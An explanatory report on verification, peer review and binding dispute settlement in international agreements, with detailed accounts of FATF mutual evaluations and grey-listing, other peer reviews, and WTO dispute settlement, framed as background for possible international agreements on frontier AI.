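# Periodic peer review and binding dispute settlement in international agreements, and their proposed use for AI

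## Compliance, review and adjudication between states

A government that signs an international agreement takes on obligations, such as destroying a class of weapon or keeping a tariff below a ceiling, usually because others take on the same obligations. It therefore needs a way to learn whether the others comply, and a way to settle disputes when it thinks they have not. Two designs for this recur across many fields of international law. In periodic peer review, governments examine one another's conduct on a schedule and usually publish findings and recommendations. In binding dispute settlement, one government complains about another, and a third party, often a panel of a few adjudicators appointed for that case, issues a decision that both must follow.

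Compliance also matters for agreements on AI because governments may refuse to limit frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, unless they can trust their rivals to keep to the same limits. One-sided restraint could put a state at a strategic disadvantage, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) explain in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

### Why no police force stands behind a treaty

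Inside a country, a legislature can bind people who voted against a law, and police and courts can enforce it against them. States have no such authority above them. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, traces the difference to consent, since with few exceptions a rule binds a state only if that state accepted it, and so the governments that will be bound by a treaty also write it.

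The United Nations Security Council is the nearest thing to an international executive. Its decisions bind all member states, and it can impose sanctions or authorise force. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, explains why these powers often fail to secure compliance. Any permanent member can veto a resolution, governments ignore many of the resolutions that pass, and economic sanctions usually take too long to work in arms control. In 1993 the United States used satellite images to persuade the Council that North Korea was violating its nuclear commitments. The Council never acted, and North Korea, South Korea, Japan and the United States dealt with the violation among themselves. The handbook records an exception in Iraq, where the Council imposed sanctions and authorised force to make the government give up its weapons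 programmes.

International courts have a similar gap. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, can generally hear a case only if both sides consent. Some states have consented in advance to cases brought by any other state that has done the same, and they must then appear and accept the verdict. States that have not consented in advance can decline to take part.

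That leaves states to put pressure on each other. *Implementation and Compliance in International Law* (Burci, Chabert and colleagues, 2023) lists the three usual forms: a state that breaks an agreement damages its reputation, its partners may stop complying too, and they may retaliate.

### Verification, review, adjudication and enforcement

Talk of "monitoring" or "enforcing" an agreement often runs four separate tasks together. Imagine a treaty that allows each party 500 tanks. Inspectors visit a state's depots and count 540 vehicles: that is verification, the finding of facts. Officials from other governments look at how the state manages its forces, conclude that its record-keeping is poor and advise it to set up a proper register: that is review, which judges performance and recommends improvements. A neighbour files a complaint, and the state replies that forty of the vehicles only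 look like tanks and fall outside the treaty. Somebody now has to decide what counts as a tank, and that is adjudication. If the decision goes against the state and it keeps the vehicles anyway, the others may suspend its trade privileges or technical aid, which is enforcement, the imposing of a cost. (The look-alikes are a real problem. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe required its parties to report them alongside the real thing.)

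UNIDIR's definition of verification is wider, since it includes the judgement about compliance that follows from the facts. Establishing the facts and judging compliance are worth keeping apart because governments can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the facts amount to a breach. UNIDIR is firm, however, that verification cannot take the place of enforcement. Even with credible evidence of a violation, the other parties may do nothing, either because inaction is politically convenient or because they cannot agree that the violation was intentional.

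Self-reporting, the most common way of monitoring states under a treaty, is weaker than any of the four. Under the International Health Regulations, the World Health Organization's (WHO) binding rules on the spread of disease, governments score their own readiness every year, and nobody critically reviews the scores. Governments can also invite a team of outside experts to assess them. *Lessons from the Paris Agreement for International Pandemic Law and Beyond*, a chapter on how treaties secure compliance, cites an estimate that states score themselves about 20 per cent higher than the outside teams do.

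### How peer review differs from a ruling

Pagani's *Peer Review*, a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gives the usual definition of peer review, in which other states systematically examine and assess a state's performance to help it improve its policies, adopt best practices and comply with established standards. The OECD conducts dozens of these reviews a year. Every member takes its turn, so a review carries no accusation, and each examiner knows that it will be examined later. Reviews mostly produce advice, and according to Burci and colleagues, states receive feedback and specific recommendations without facing "hard sanctions".

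A panel acts only after someone complains. *Lessons from the Paris Agreement* describes the typical dispute as bilateral, often about past events, and limited to the issues that litigants choose to suit their own strategic interests. For that reason, the chapter argues for much wider use of regular, cooperative review, with courts and tribunals continuing alongside it. The argument has some force, because a breach that harms a hundred states slightly may never draw a complaint, whereas a review that covers everyone will eventually reach the offender. But that can take years, and a government can ignore the advice it receives. A ruling at least gives a definite answer to a legal question, and the loser has a duty to act on it.

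Many agreements have both procedures or neither. The World Trade Organization (WTO) periodically reviews each member's trade policy and also has panels that rule on complaints. UNIDIR's survey of arms treaties finds no provision for disputes or enforcement in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons, or in the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The most common clause in arms treaties only urges the parties to "consult and cooperate". Of the multilateral disarmament bodies that UNIDIR covered in 2003, only the International Atomic Energy Agency had a statute requiring unresolved disputes to be referred to the ICJ.

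Environmental treaties often use a method between peer review and binding dispute settlement, in which a standing committee takes up the case of a state that has fallen behind on its obligations and tries to help it meet them. Some older arrangements, such as the one under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, also include some enforcement, but the Paris Agreement on climate change and other recent treaties do not.

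### Compliance and effectiveness

Compliance means that conduct matches the rule. Effectiveness, in Raustiala's definition, is the degree to which the rule brings about a desired change in conduct. The two can come apart completely, and the simplest way for that to happen is for states to promise what they already do. For most of their history the international whaling treaties set total quotas at roughly the number of whales that the industry wanted to catch. Compliance was nearly perfect and the treaties changed almost nothing. (Even the compliance may have been partly an illusion: evidence emerged later that the Soviet Union had falsified its catch figures and may have exceeded the quotas substantially.)

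A law can also improve conditions without achieving compliance. Los Angeles breached American air-quality standards for decades. In the late 1980s it could exceed the federal ozone limit on 180 days in a year; for 1999 the Environmental Protection Agency expected fewer than 60. The city was still failing to comply, but its air had improved a good deal. Raustiala gives the law some of the credit, though he allows that other factors may have played a part.

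This matters more between states than within them because governments choose the obligations they will have to meet. A high rate of compliance may mean that a treaty works, or that it requires very little. Burci and colleagues cite a blunt version of this trade-off, the "compliance trilemma", in which negotiators can have only two of wide participation, ambitious commitments and high compliance.

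Effectiveness is the more useful quantity but much harder to measure, because it compares what happened with what would have happened without the agreement, which nobody can observe. Hafner-Burton, Victor and Lupu (2012), in *Political Science Research on International Law*, add that the effect can be negative, since some institutions provoke a backlash at home that leaves a government less willing to cooperate than before.

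### The selection effect

Comparing states that signed an agreement with states that did not is an unreliable way to measure the agreement's effect. States choose whether to sign, and those that do may already have been more likely to comply.

A selection effect arises when the states or disputes that enter a procedure differ from those that stay out in ways that also bear on the result. Suppose 100 states may sign an agreement that changes no state's behaviour. Sixty already meet its standard and forty do not. Fifty of the sixty sign, because they would have to change very little, but only five of the forty do. Of the 55 signatories, 50 meet the standard (91 per cent), compared with 10 of the 45 non-signatories (22 per cent). The agreement caused none of this gap of 69 percentage points.

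Selection also affects the success rate of dispute rulings, sometimes in the opposite direction. Suppose that governments commit 100 breaches. In 80 cases the offender backs down as soon as a complainant threatens to go to a panel. The other 20 cases go to a ruling, and 10 of the losers then comply. The success rate of rulings is 50 per cent, even though the system corrected 90 of the 100 breaches. If complainants instead brought only the cases in which they expected the other side to give way, the success rate of rulings would make the system look better than it is.

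The best-known real example concerns Article VIII of the treaty that governs the International Monetary Fund (IMF), under which a state promises not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions such as imports. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, used yearly records for up to 133 IMF members between 1967 and 1997. Signatories had restrictions in 350 of 1,354 observations (about 26 per cent), compared with 1,326 of 1,746 (about 76 per cent) for non-signatories. However, among states that eventually signed, the share with restrictions had already fallen from 70 to 31 per cent in the few years before they signed, and the IMF had been encouraging members to sign once they had removed their restrictions. An earlier study by the political scientist Beth Simmons had estimated that the commitment made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely. After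 correcting for selection, Von Stein reduced the estimate to 13 points and concluded that the legal promise itself had little effect.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, accepted that selection was a real problem but disputed nearly everything else in von Stein's analysis. They argued that a treaty can screen out unwilling states and still constrain those that join, and that a government that lifts its restrictions so that it can sign is arguably already responding to the treaty. When they reran von Stein's model, correcting for selection lowered the estimate only from about 14 points to 10 for states in the first year after their last restriction. Most of the drop from 27 points came from other choices, above all how each model handled the passage of time. When they compared signatories with non-signatories that closely resembled them, they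 found an effect near the original one. Careful researchers using the same records therefore reached estimates that differ by a factor of two, which is a reason for caution about any single estimate of what a treaty or a review achieves.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Legal texts establish what governments promised and which steps a procedure allows. Under the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, for example, a state may refuse a short-notice challenge inspection, as long as it does so within two hours and gives reasonable assurances that the site holds nothing the treaty limits. But the text doesn't show how often states refuse or how other states respond.

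Given its assumptions, a theoretical model can show that self-interested states could sustain an agreement by threatening retaliation, and under what conditions the threat would fail. Finding out whether real governments meet those conditions requires observing them.

Experiments avoid the selection problem by assigning treatment at random. Von Stein gives the example of a new drug, which doctors assign at random because the sick would take it and the healthy would not if patients chose for themselves. No one can assign treaties to states at random. Researchers can randomise what individuals see or which rules they play under, which gives good evidence about cause and effect in those people, but applying the results from students or voters to foreign ministries remains guesswork. Occasionally a change in the law comes close to an experiment. Raustiala notes that when Montana replaced its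 daytime speed limit with a duty to drive reasonably, the share of drivers above 80 miles an hour rose from 2 to 5 per cent in the opening months. The limit had made a large difference to a small group of drivers, while most had never needed it.

Surveys record people's beliefs, including those of diplomats and officials who attend reviews and know things that no document contains. Surveys are weaker evidence that a review changed anything, since participants may overrate a process they have spent years on.

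Statistical studies cover many states over many years and can reveal patterns that no single case would. Besides dealing with selection, they must measure the right thing. WHO's national readiness scores poorly predicted how countries coped with COVID-19, so a study showing that reviews raised those scores would not have shown that the reviews made anyone safer. Hafner-Burton and colleagues think research on trade has made the most progress in measuring effects. Even there, the studies they survey link the WTO and its predecessor to higher trade for only some members, and scholars still dispute the result.

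Case histories can follow a single dispute from the first complaint to the final concession, so they come closest to showing why a government gave way or refused. One well-documented refusal by a powerful state disproves the claim that such states always comply, but it does not show how common refusal is. The choice of cases can also bias the findings. Hafner-Burton and colleagues observe that scholars tend to study cooperation that succeeded.

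## Peer review as the rules lay it down

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), founded in 1989, runs one of the most demanding peer reviews between governments. It sets international standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction, and its members assess one another's compliance in reviews called mutual evaluations. Each review produces ratings, and FATF can put a country with poor ratings on a public list that banks around the world consult.

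FATF cannot enforce its standards, the 40 Recommendations. But the Institute for Financial Integrity's *Understanding the FATF* (2026), a guide for banks and other firms, notes that almost every government has endorsed them and that many people regard them as binding in practice. FATF has 38 member jurisdictions and two member organisations, and regional bodies built on the same model evaluate most other countries. Large powers are evaluated too, and the United States and China were both due to host assessors in 2026.

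The current round of evaluations, the fifth, began in 2024. FATF (2022) planned it as a six-year cycle because earlier rounds had lasted ten years on average. The October 2024 text of the procedures (FATF 2024) sets out each step, but FATF amended the procedures again in June 2026, so some deadlines may have changed.

### Before the assessors arrive

When a country is evaluated depends mainly on the date of its last evaluation, and then on its risk of illicit finance and the size of its economy and financial sector. The plenary, the meeting of all members, takes place three times a year and normally has time for two or three reports per meeting. That allows between 36 and 54 reports over six years. At two reports per meeting, FATF would not quite manage to evaluate all its own members. So far it has kept roughly to plan. The plenary adopted the first two reports of the round in October 2025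 (FATF 2025), three more in February 2026 and two in June.

Preparation starts at least 18 months before the plenary discussion. Seven months before the visit, the country submits a questionnaire about its laws, along with its own account of the risks it faces. Three months later, it submits evidence that its system produces results. The burden of proof lies with the country throughout, so it gains little by withholding evidence. If it misses its deadlines and postponement isn't practical, the assessors finish the report with what they have.

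The review starts from the country's self-assessment, but FATF also asks its other members and the regional bodies how well the country has cooperated with them, for instance when their police or courts asked for help. The assessors can also use credible outside sources, which they list in an annex. The country sees all of this feedback and may respond to it.

A team usually has five or six experts, with at least one each from law, finance and law enforcement. Most come from other member governments. FATF's president appoints them, and the country under review has no say in the choice, according to *Mutual Evaluations*, FATF's guide to the process. Each member must supply a minimum share of assessors and reviewers, and any that has not done so by June 2031 must pay a charge equal to the value of the missing work.

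The assessors first examine the country's laws remotely. For each criterion under a Recommendation, they record whether the country meets it fully, mostly, partly or not at all. They reassess a Recommendation only if the country's rules or FATF's standard have changed since the last assessment, or if something casts doubt on the old rating. The country comments on two drafts of this legal analysis before the assessors visit.

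### The visit and the two sets of ratings

The visit lasts about 13 to 16 working days, including nine or ten days of meetings with officials, banks and other businesses. The assessors should be able to talk to firms without a government official present if they think one would make people less open. At the closing meeting, they give the government a written summary of their preliminary findings.

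The assessors then rate technical compliance and effectiveness, for which FATF's *5th Round Revised Methodology* has separate criteria. Technical compliance is whether the country has the required laws and institutions. They rate the country compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant on each of the 40 Recommendations. Effectiveness is whether the system works. They rate it high, substantial, moderate or low on each of 11 outcomes, such as whether the authorities prosecute money launderers and confiscate criminal property. As the Institute for Financial Integrity explains, "moderate" means that the country achieves the outcome only to some extent and needs major improvements.

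Suppose that a country has copied FATF's definition of money laundering into its criminal code word for word, but its prosecutors have brought two cases in five years. It could be compliant on the law and low on the result. FATF used to concentrate on the law, and moved its main focus to results after finding that statutes on the books were not enough. (Its "effectiveness" is a narrower idea than Raustiala's. A high rating means that a national system works, and leaves open whether FATF had anything to do with it.)

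### Who can change the report

At least 29 weeks pass between the visit and the plenary. The country has four weeks to comment on a first draft of the full report. Three outside reviewers, from countries other than the assessors' own, check the second draft for errors and consistency with earlier evaluations, but they cannot alter it. The country and the assessors then meet face to face to settle what they can. All members receive the text six weeks before the plenary. A working group cuts the remaining disputes to about five, and never more than seven. The plenary spends three or four hours on them.

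The voting rule strongly favours the assessors. Their draft findings and ratings stand unless the other members reach a consensus to change them, and the country under review has no vote. A government that dislikes a rating must therefore persuade every other member to change it. The plenary still has the final say on the text, and can adopt a report subject to amendments or, if the problems are large, postpone it to the next meeting.

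After the plenary adopts a report, governments and regional bodies have two weeks to point out serious flaws. Unless at least two of them raise the same flaw, FATF publishes the report, normally within six weeks of adoption. Publication may take longer in practice. The plenary adopted the reports on Canada and Türkiye in June 2026, and FATF (2026) expected to publish them in September or October.

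### Follow-up and the route to the grey list

Each report comes with a roadmap of key recommended actions, normally at most two or three for each outcome. The country has three years to address all of them, leaving at most minor improvements to make. Its ratings determine how closely its progress is checked.

FATF places countries with good ratings in regular follow-up. After three years they report on their own progress, and nobody analyses their claims about results unless the plenary asks. FATF publishes only the part of the report about laws.

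FATF places countries with larger problems in enhanced follow-up. A country qualifies if it receives at least one low or six moderate ratings for effectiveness, one non-compliant or five partially compliant ratings for its laws, or a partially compliant rating on any of six core Recommendations, which include checks on customers, record-keeping and the reporting of suspicious transactions. Experts from other governments analyse the country's progress report. If the country has not done enough, FATF sends a mission to its ministers, and may later issue a formal statement and consider suspending its membership.

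The worst performers go to the International Co-operation Review Group (ICRG), which runs the process that leads to the grey list. The plenary refers a country there if it has any of the following:

- partially compliant or non-compliant ratings on 15 or more Recommendations (the Institute for Financial Integrity's guide gives 20, the threshold from the previous round);
- such ratings on three or more of the six core Recommendations;
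- low or moderate ratings on nine or more of the 11 outcomes, at least two of them low;
- low ratings on six or more outcomes.

A single rating can therefore make a large difference. For example, a country with acceptable laws that scores low on two outcomes, moderate on seven and substantial on two meets the third test. If its diplomats persuade the plenary to raise one moderate rating to substantial, it has only eight poor outcomes and goes into enhanced follow-up instead. It then has three years before its next report, rather than one year before a possible public listing.

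A country can come under ICRG review for reasons other than its ratings. Any delegation can nominate a country based on direct and specific knowledge of, for example, a persistent refusal to help foreign investigators. A country also becomes subject to review if it takes no part in FATF or a regional body, or does not allow timely publication of its report.

The group concentrates on countries that matter most to the financial system: FATF members, high-income countries, and others whose broad money (roughly, cash and bank deposits) exceeds 10 billion US dollars. The remaining countries stay in a pool, and the group can move them into active review at any time. A country under active review generally has 12 months to work through its roadmap, or two years if it is one of the least developed countries. Experts from FATF and the regional bodies then judge its progress. If important actions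 remain undone, the experts draft a revised roadmap with deadlines, and FATF asks the government for a high-level political commitment to it. Once the plenary adopts that roadmap, FATF adds the country to its public list of those under increased monitoring, known as the grey list.

A bad evaluation thus leads to listing only after about a year, and at least two and a half years after the country and FATF first agreed a timetable. Grey-listing also implies some cooperation, since according to FATF (2026) a listed country has committed itself to an action plan. A government that refuses to commit, or stalls, faces harsher measures. FATF first issues a statement asking other countries to have their banks apply extra checks, and then calls for countermeasures. In October 2026, FATF was calling for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, and for extra checks in dealings with Myanmar, according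 to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026).

To leave the grey list, a country must complete its revised roadmap. At least five assessors must then visit, normally for two days, and confirm that the reforms are in place and likely to last. Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco came off the list in October 2026, while Vietnam stayed on with a warning about slow reform (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*, Reuters).

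FATF leaves most of the punishment to banks. According to the Institute for Financial Integrity, banks use the evaluations in their own ratings of country risk, and put clients from badly rated countries through more checks or turn them away. This gives firms in those countries a reason to press their government for reform, or at least for a better standing with FATF.

### Five other peer reviews and an audit

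The UN's Universal Periodic Review covers the human rights record of all 193 member states. According to the reference article *Universal Periodic Review*, the Human Rights Council's 47 members form the working group that conducts it, but any UN member may speak. The review is based on three documents: a report by the government, a compilation of findings by UN bodies, and a summary of submissions from campaign groups and others. Nobody visits the country. Diplomats ask questions and make recommendations, often more than 200 in all, during a three-and-a-half-hour session in Geneva.

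The recommendations come from individual states, so they can contradict one another, and the Council does not combine them into a single judgement. The reviewed government either supports or "notes" each one. It cannot remove a recommendation from the report, but it has no duty to act on those it notes. The next review, about five years later, is supposed to focus on what the government accepted, which gives governments some reason to accept only what they already plan to do. *Strengthening the Universal Periodic Review* (2026), by UPR Info, an organisation that promotes human rights through the reviews, lists universality, cooperation and equal treatment among the core principles. Universality is hard to achieve if a government stays away, as the United States did in November 2025. Under Council resolution 5/1, which set up the procedure, the Council will address persistent non-cooperation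 "as appropriate", with no set penalty.

The WTO keeps review separate from enforcement. Annex 3 of the agreement that founded the organisation created the Trade Policy Review Mechanism to make members' trade policies more transparent. The annex rules out using the mechanism as "a basis for the enforcement of specific obligations", for dispute settlement or to impose new commitments. The WTO's secretariat writes one report on its own responsibility, and the government under review writes another. All the members then meet to discuss the reports and question the government, but there are no ratings. The WTO publishes both reports and the minutes of the meeting. The four largest traders have a review every three years, the next 16 every five and the rest every seven, with longer gaps possible for the least developed countries.

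If the secretariat describes a subsidy that looks illegal, other members can ask about it, but to get a ruling one of them must file a separate complaint and prove its case there. This separation probably makes governments more forthcoming, since an honest answer in the review is less likely to be used as evidence against them. The drawback is that the review can uncover a breach but do nothing further about it.

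The OECD's Working Group on Bribery is closer to FATF. Its members are the parties to the 1997 Anti-Bribery Convention, which requires countries to make it a crime to bribe foreign officials. Two countries lead each examination. Their experts send a questionnaire, visit the country under review and interview prosecutors, companies and civil society groups as well as officials. The working group adopts the report by consensus, but the country under review cannot veto it. The group then publishes the report, which gives no formal grades. A country that ignores the recommendations may face a repeat evaluation, a mission to its ministers or a critical public statement.

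Neither FATF nor the OECD group gives the reviewed country a veto. But an OECD report needs the agreement of all the other members, so a single friendly government could in principle hold out for softer wording. At FATF, a friendly government cannot soften a rating alone, because the assessors' draft stands by default.

The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, which applies to civil nuclear power stations on land, relies almost entirely on what governments write about themselves. Each party submits a national report, the others read it and send questions, and all the parties discuss the answers at a review meeting. The convention gives nobody a right to inspect a reactor, and the International Atomic Energy Agency sends safety missions only to countries that invite them. Article 27 makes the debates confidential, and the parties must agree by consensus on the public summary of each meeting.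 Review meetings must be no more than three years apart, but the pandemic forced a postponement, and none was held between 2017 and 2023.

Under the Paris Agreement, governments report every two years on their emissions and on progress towards their own targets, though the least developed countries and small island states have more latitude. Technical experts nominated by governments check each report. Some visit the country and others work from a desk. The agreement requires them to be "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive". Detailed rules from 2018 also forbid them to make political judgements or to assess whether a country's target is adequate, even if the target demands almost nothing. They publish their findings with suggestions for better reporting, and the country then answers questions from other governments. A separate committee helps countries in difficulty, but it can take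 up significant and persistent inconsistencies in a country's reporting only with that country's consent.

The safety audits of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air transport, are not peer reviews, because the auditors work for ICAO and not for other governments. They examine how well a state oversees aviation, checking whether it has adequate laws, enough trained inspectors, and proper procedures for licensing airlines and investigating accidents. They use a standard set of questions, study documents and visit the country, and ICAO publishes a score based on the share of satisfactory answers. The state must then produce a plan to correct any failings. If the auditors find an immediate danger, ICAO declares a "significant safety concern" and alerts other governments. ICAO has no power to ground an airline. As with FATF, the consequences of a bad result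 come from outsiders who act on the published finding, in this case other states, which can restrict flights from a country whose oversight they no longer trust.

### The procedures compared

| Procedure | Who reviews | Evidence | Ratings | What is public | How often | Who can block the report | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FATF mutual evaluation | Five or six experts, mostly from member governments | Country's submissions, feedback from other countries, outside sources, visit | 40 for laws, 11 for results | Full report; only part of regular follow-up | Six-year round | Not the reviewed country; changes need a consensus of the others | Closer follow-up, grey list, calls for countermeasures |
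| UN Universal Periodic Review | Any UN member state | Government report, UN findings, submissions from campaign groups and others | None | Documents, session and all recommendations | About every five years | Reviewed country can note recommendations but not delete them | Questions at the next review |
| WTO Trade Policy Review | Secretariat and all members | Government report, secretariat's research, members' questions | None | Both reports and the minutes | Every three, five or seven years, by share of trade | Nobody; secretariat reports on its own responsibility | Questions; any legal complaint is separate |
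| OECD Working Group on Bribery | Experts from two lead countries, then all members | Questionnaire, visit, interviews inside and outside government | None | Full report | Once in each phase, usually several years apart | Any member except the reviewed country | Repeat evaluation, mission to ministers, public statement |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | Other parties | National report and written answers | None | Joint summary and most national reports; debates are secret | At most three years apart under the text | Any party can block the joint summary | Questions at the next meeting |
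| Paris Agreement expert review | Experts whom governments nominate | National report, answers, sometimes a visit | None | Review report | Every two years, with exceptions | Nobody; the country comments on a draft | Suggestions; help from a committee |
| ICAO safety audit | ICAO's own auditors | State's answers, documents, visit | Percentage score | Score and unresolved serious concerns | No fixed interval; ICAO monitors continuously | Nobody; the state comments on a draft | Correction plan; other states may restrict flights |

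### Weaknesses in the rules

Each of these procedures starts with a government's report on itself, and some rely on little else. This is a serious weakness if governments overrate themselves, as they appear to do when they score their own readiness for epidemics. The Convention on Nuclear Safety has the least protection against this, because a reviewer who doubts a national report can only ask another question. FATF has strong checks during the evaluation, but afterwards it leaves the best-rated countries' claims about results largely unexamined.

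Long notice is a problem too. A country knows many months ahead when FATF's assessors will come, and a law counts towards its rating if it is in force by the last day of the visit, so a government can pass missing statutes just in time. Ratings for results are harder to improve quickly, because prosecutions and confiscations take years to build up. If a country later repeals its reforms, the plenary can order a new report on the laws concerned, but only if someone notices the repeal.

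Reviews tend to be either frequent or thorough, but not both, mainly because thorough reviews need so many people. One FATF evaluation occupies five or six assessors and three reviewers intermittently for more than a year, and FATF hopes only to keep the gap between a country's evaluations under 11 years. The Paris reviews happen every two years but have a narrow technical scope. In a field where conditions change within months, even a two-year-old finding may describe a system that no longer exists.

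Assessors may be lenient because colleagues of the officials they criticise may later review the assessors' own country. FATF tries to limit this risk with mandatory training, declarations of conflicts of interest and reviewers from other countries. It also requires consensus to change a rating, which helps protect assessors from lobbying because a country must persuade every member. But every public statement about a country also requires consensus, and the existing position stands if the plenary cannot agree. A country that could not get its ratings changed may therefore still escape a harsher public statement if one other member objects to the statement.

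## Binding dispute settlement as the rules lay it down

World trade law used to give a government that lost a dispute a veto like the one each FATF member has over public statements. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which governed most world trade before the WTO opened in 1995, panels of experts heard complaints. But a panel's report took effect only if all the members, including the loser, agreed to adopt it.

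In 1985, for example, a GATT panel sided with the United States over the European Community's tariff preferences for Mediterranean citrus fruit. The Community withheld its agreement, so the report never took effect. The United States then raised tariffs on European pasta, and the Community responded by raising tariffs on American lemons and walnuts. Losing parties often let reports take effect, probably because they expected to bring cases of their own, but complainants could never count on this.

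### Negative consensus

The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* (1994) reversed this rule. The members, meeting as the Dispute Settlement Body, now adopt a report unless everyone present agrees to reject it. This rule, known as negative consensus, makes adoption practically automatic. If 99 of the 100 governments at a meeting oppose a ruling, it still stands as long as the winner supports it, whereas under GATT any one of the 99 could have blocked it.

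Negative consensus also applies when members set up a panel and when they authorise retaliation, which means suspending trade benefits owed to a government that has not carried out a ruling. The drafters kept ordinary consensus for all other decisions, including the appointment of appeal judges.

### From complaint to ruling

Only governments can bring a case, so a company that loses business to an illegal tariff has to persuade its own government to act. The government first requests consultations, which are confidential talks with the other side. If 60 days pass without a settlement (20 in urgent cases, such as those about perishable goods), it may ask for a panel.

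The respondent can block the first request for a panel but not the second. According to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), the United States blocked Brazil's first request on 24 November 2026. Brazil was contesting additional US duties of 25 and 12.5 per cent. If Brazil repeats its request at a later meeting, the United States cannot block the panel on its own.

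A panel normally has three members, often trade diplomats or lawyers who keep their regular jobs. The WTO's secretariat proposes names, and citizens of the disputing countries cannot serve unless both sides agree. If the parties have not agreed on a panel after 20 days, either can ask the WTO's director-general to choose one within ten days, so a respondent cannot stall indefinitely by rejecting candidates.

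The panel reads two rounds of written arguments and holds two hearings, at which other interested members can also speak. It may ask anyone for information, though the rules say only that governments "should" answer. Once the complainant has proved a breach, the respondent has to show that it did no harm. The panel lets both sides comment on an interim report before it issues the final one. It should finish within six months of its appointment, and its report should be circulated to all members within nine months of the panel's establishment.

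Either side can then appeal on points of law, but not on the facts. The Appellate Body consists of seven judges, whom the members appoint for four years, renewable once. Three of them hear each case. They have 60 days, or 90 at most, and can uphold, change or reverse the panel's legal findings. The members adopt the result within 30 days. If nobody appeals, they adopt the panel's report within 60 days of its circulation.

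The parties to a dispute can agree to slow the process. According to the WTO, China and Türkiye had the adoption of a July report on Turkish measures against Chinese electric vehicles delayed again in November 2026 because they were still seeking a settlement.

### What happens if the loser does not comply

A ruling requires the losing party to bring its law or policy into line with the treaty, and usually leaves it to decide how. If it can't do so immediately, it gets a "reasonable period of time". The parties agree on the length or an arbitrator sets it, with 15 months as the guideline. If they later disagree about whether a new law complies with the treaty, a compliance panel, made up of the original panellists where possible, has 90 days to decide.

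A government that still has not complied must offer to negotiate compensation, but it need not provide any. If the two sides have not agreed within 20 days after the compliance period ends, the winner may ask to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's goods. It should first target the sector where the breach occurred, but can go beyond that sector if retaliating there would be ineffective. The retaliation must be equivalent to the harm. If the loser disputes the figure, arbitrators set it within 60 days after the compliance period ends, and neither side can appeal their decision. The winner must stop retaliating once the loser complies or the two sides settle.

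These deadlines conflict. Members are supposed to authorise retaliation within 30 days of the end of the compliance period, long before a 90-day compliance panel could rule on whether the losing government has complied. Kaushik and Mann, in *Reforming WTO Dispute Settlement System* (2026), list this problem among the subjects of a negotiation that began in 2001 and has produced no agreement. Disputing governments usually avoid it by agreeing which step comes first.

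### Statutory time and actual time

Under the rules, a complainant can expect a final ruling after about 15 months. That allows two months for consultations, roughly one to set up the panel and 12 more until the members adopt the ruling on appeal. A full compliance period brings the total to 30 months. If the parties then disagree about compliance, a second panel (three months), an appeal and the adoption of its ruling (four) and arbitration over retaliation (two) bring the total to about 39 months.

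Disputes take much longer in practice. Bacchus and Lester (2019), in *Trade Justice Delayed Is Trade Justice Denied*, compared the WTO's first ten panel reports with the ten most recent at the time. For appeals, they compared the first ten with ten from January 2015 onwards, before a shortage of judges distorted the figures.

| Stage | Limit in the rules | First ten cases | Ten later cases |
|---|---|---|---|
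| Panel, from establishment to public report | Nine months (about 274 days) | 226 to 455 days | 365 to 1,117 days |
| Appeal | 60 days, at most 90 | 57 to 114 days | 117 to 170 days |

Ten cases at each end is a small sample, but all the later cases exceeded the limit. The WTO's own account after twenty years put most panels at about 14 months, which is consistent with this. It also described appeals as almost always finishing within three months, but that was no longer true of the ten from 2015.

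A Korean complaint about American duties on washing machines took about four years and four months from the request for consultations to the end of the compliance period, compared with 30 months under the rules' timetable. The panel alone took 779 days. Bacchus and Lester suggest that cases are slow because governments now make more claims in each one, judges have more past rulings to deal with, and private lawyers have made the proceedings more legalistic. They recommend appointing full-time panel chairs and dropping the interim report, which adds about 48 days on average and mostly lets the parties correct typing errors or repeat arguments they have lost.

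Delay helps the government that is breaking the rules. Retaliation does not cover losses suffered during the years of litigation, so a government can keep an illegal tariff in place for three years or more and face no penalty if it removes the tariff by the deadline.

### An appeal to a court with no judges

The WTO's Appellate Body has lacked the three members it needs to hear an appeal since 2019 because the United States has blocked appointments (Kaushik and Renu, 2026, *WTO Dispute Settlement Reform*). Governments that lose a case can still appeal to it.

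Under Article 16.4 of the Understanding, once a party has appealed, the members cannot consider the panel's report for adoption until the appeal is complete. An appeal that no judge can hear therefore blocks adoption indefinitely. Without adoption, the loser has no legal duty to change anything. The compliance period, which must expire before the winner can ask for retaliation, never begins. The report remains public and the winner can quote it, but its legal status is much like that of the citrus report of 1985.

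The rule is reasonable in itself, since a government should not have to obey a judgment that a higher court may be about to reverse. The drafters erred by protecting every ruling with negative consensus while letting a single member block the appointment of judges. They could have let judges stay until their successors arrived, allowed the director-general to fill empty seats, or made a panel's report final if nobody decided the appeal in time. In October 2026 members discussed making panel reports final. Meanwhile, some members have agreed to send appeals to arbitrators instead, and others promise case by case not to appeal.

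### A worked case: American meat labels

In 2008 the United States began to require shops to label beef and pork with the countries where the animal was born, raised and slaughtered. The WTO's *US – COOL* (2021) summarises the resulting dispute over country of origin labelling. Canada and Mexico, which sell live cattle and pigs to American meatpackers, complained that the labels discriminated against their animals. WTO members set up a panel in November 2009, which reported two years later. The Appellate Body ruled for Canada and Mexico in June 2012. It found that the cheapest way for a packer to comply was to buy only American animals, and that packers and farmers had to keep far more records than the information on the labels justified.

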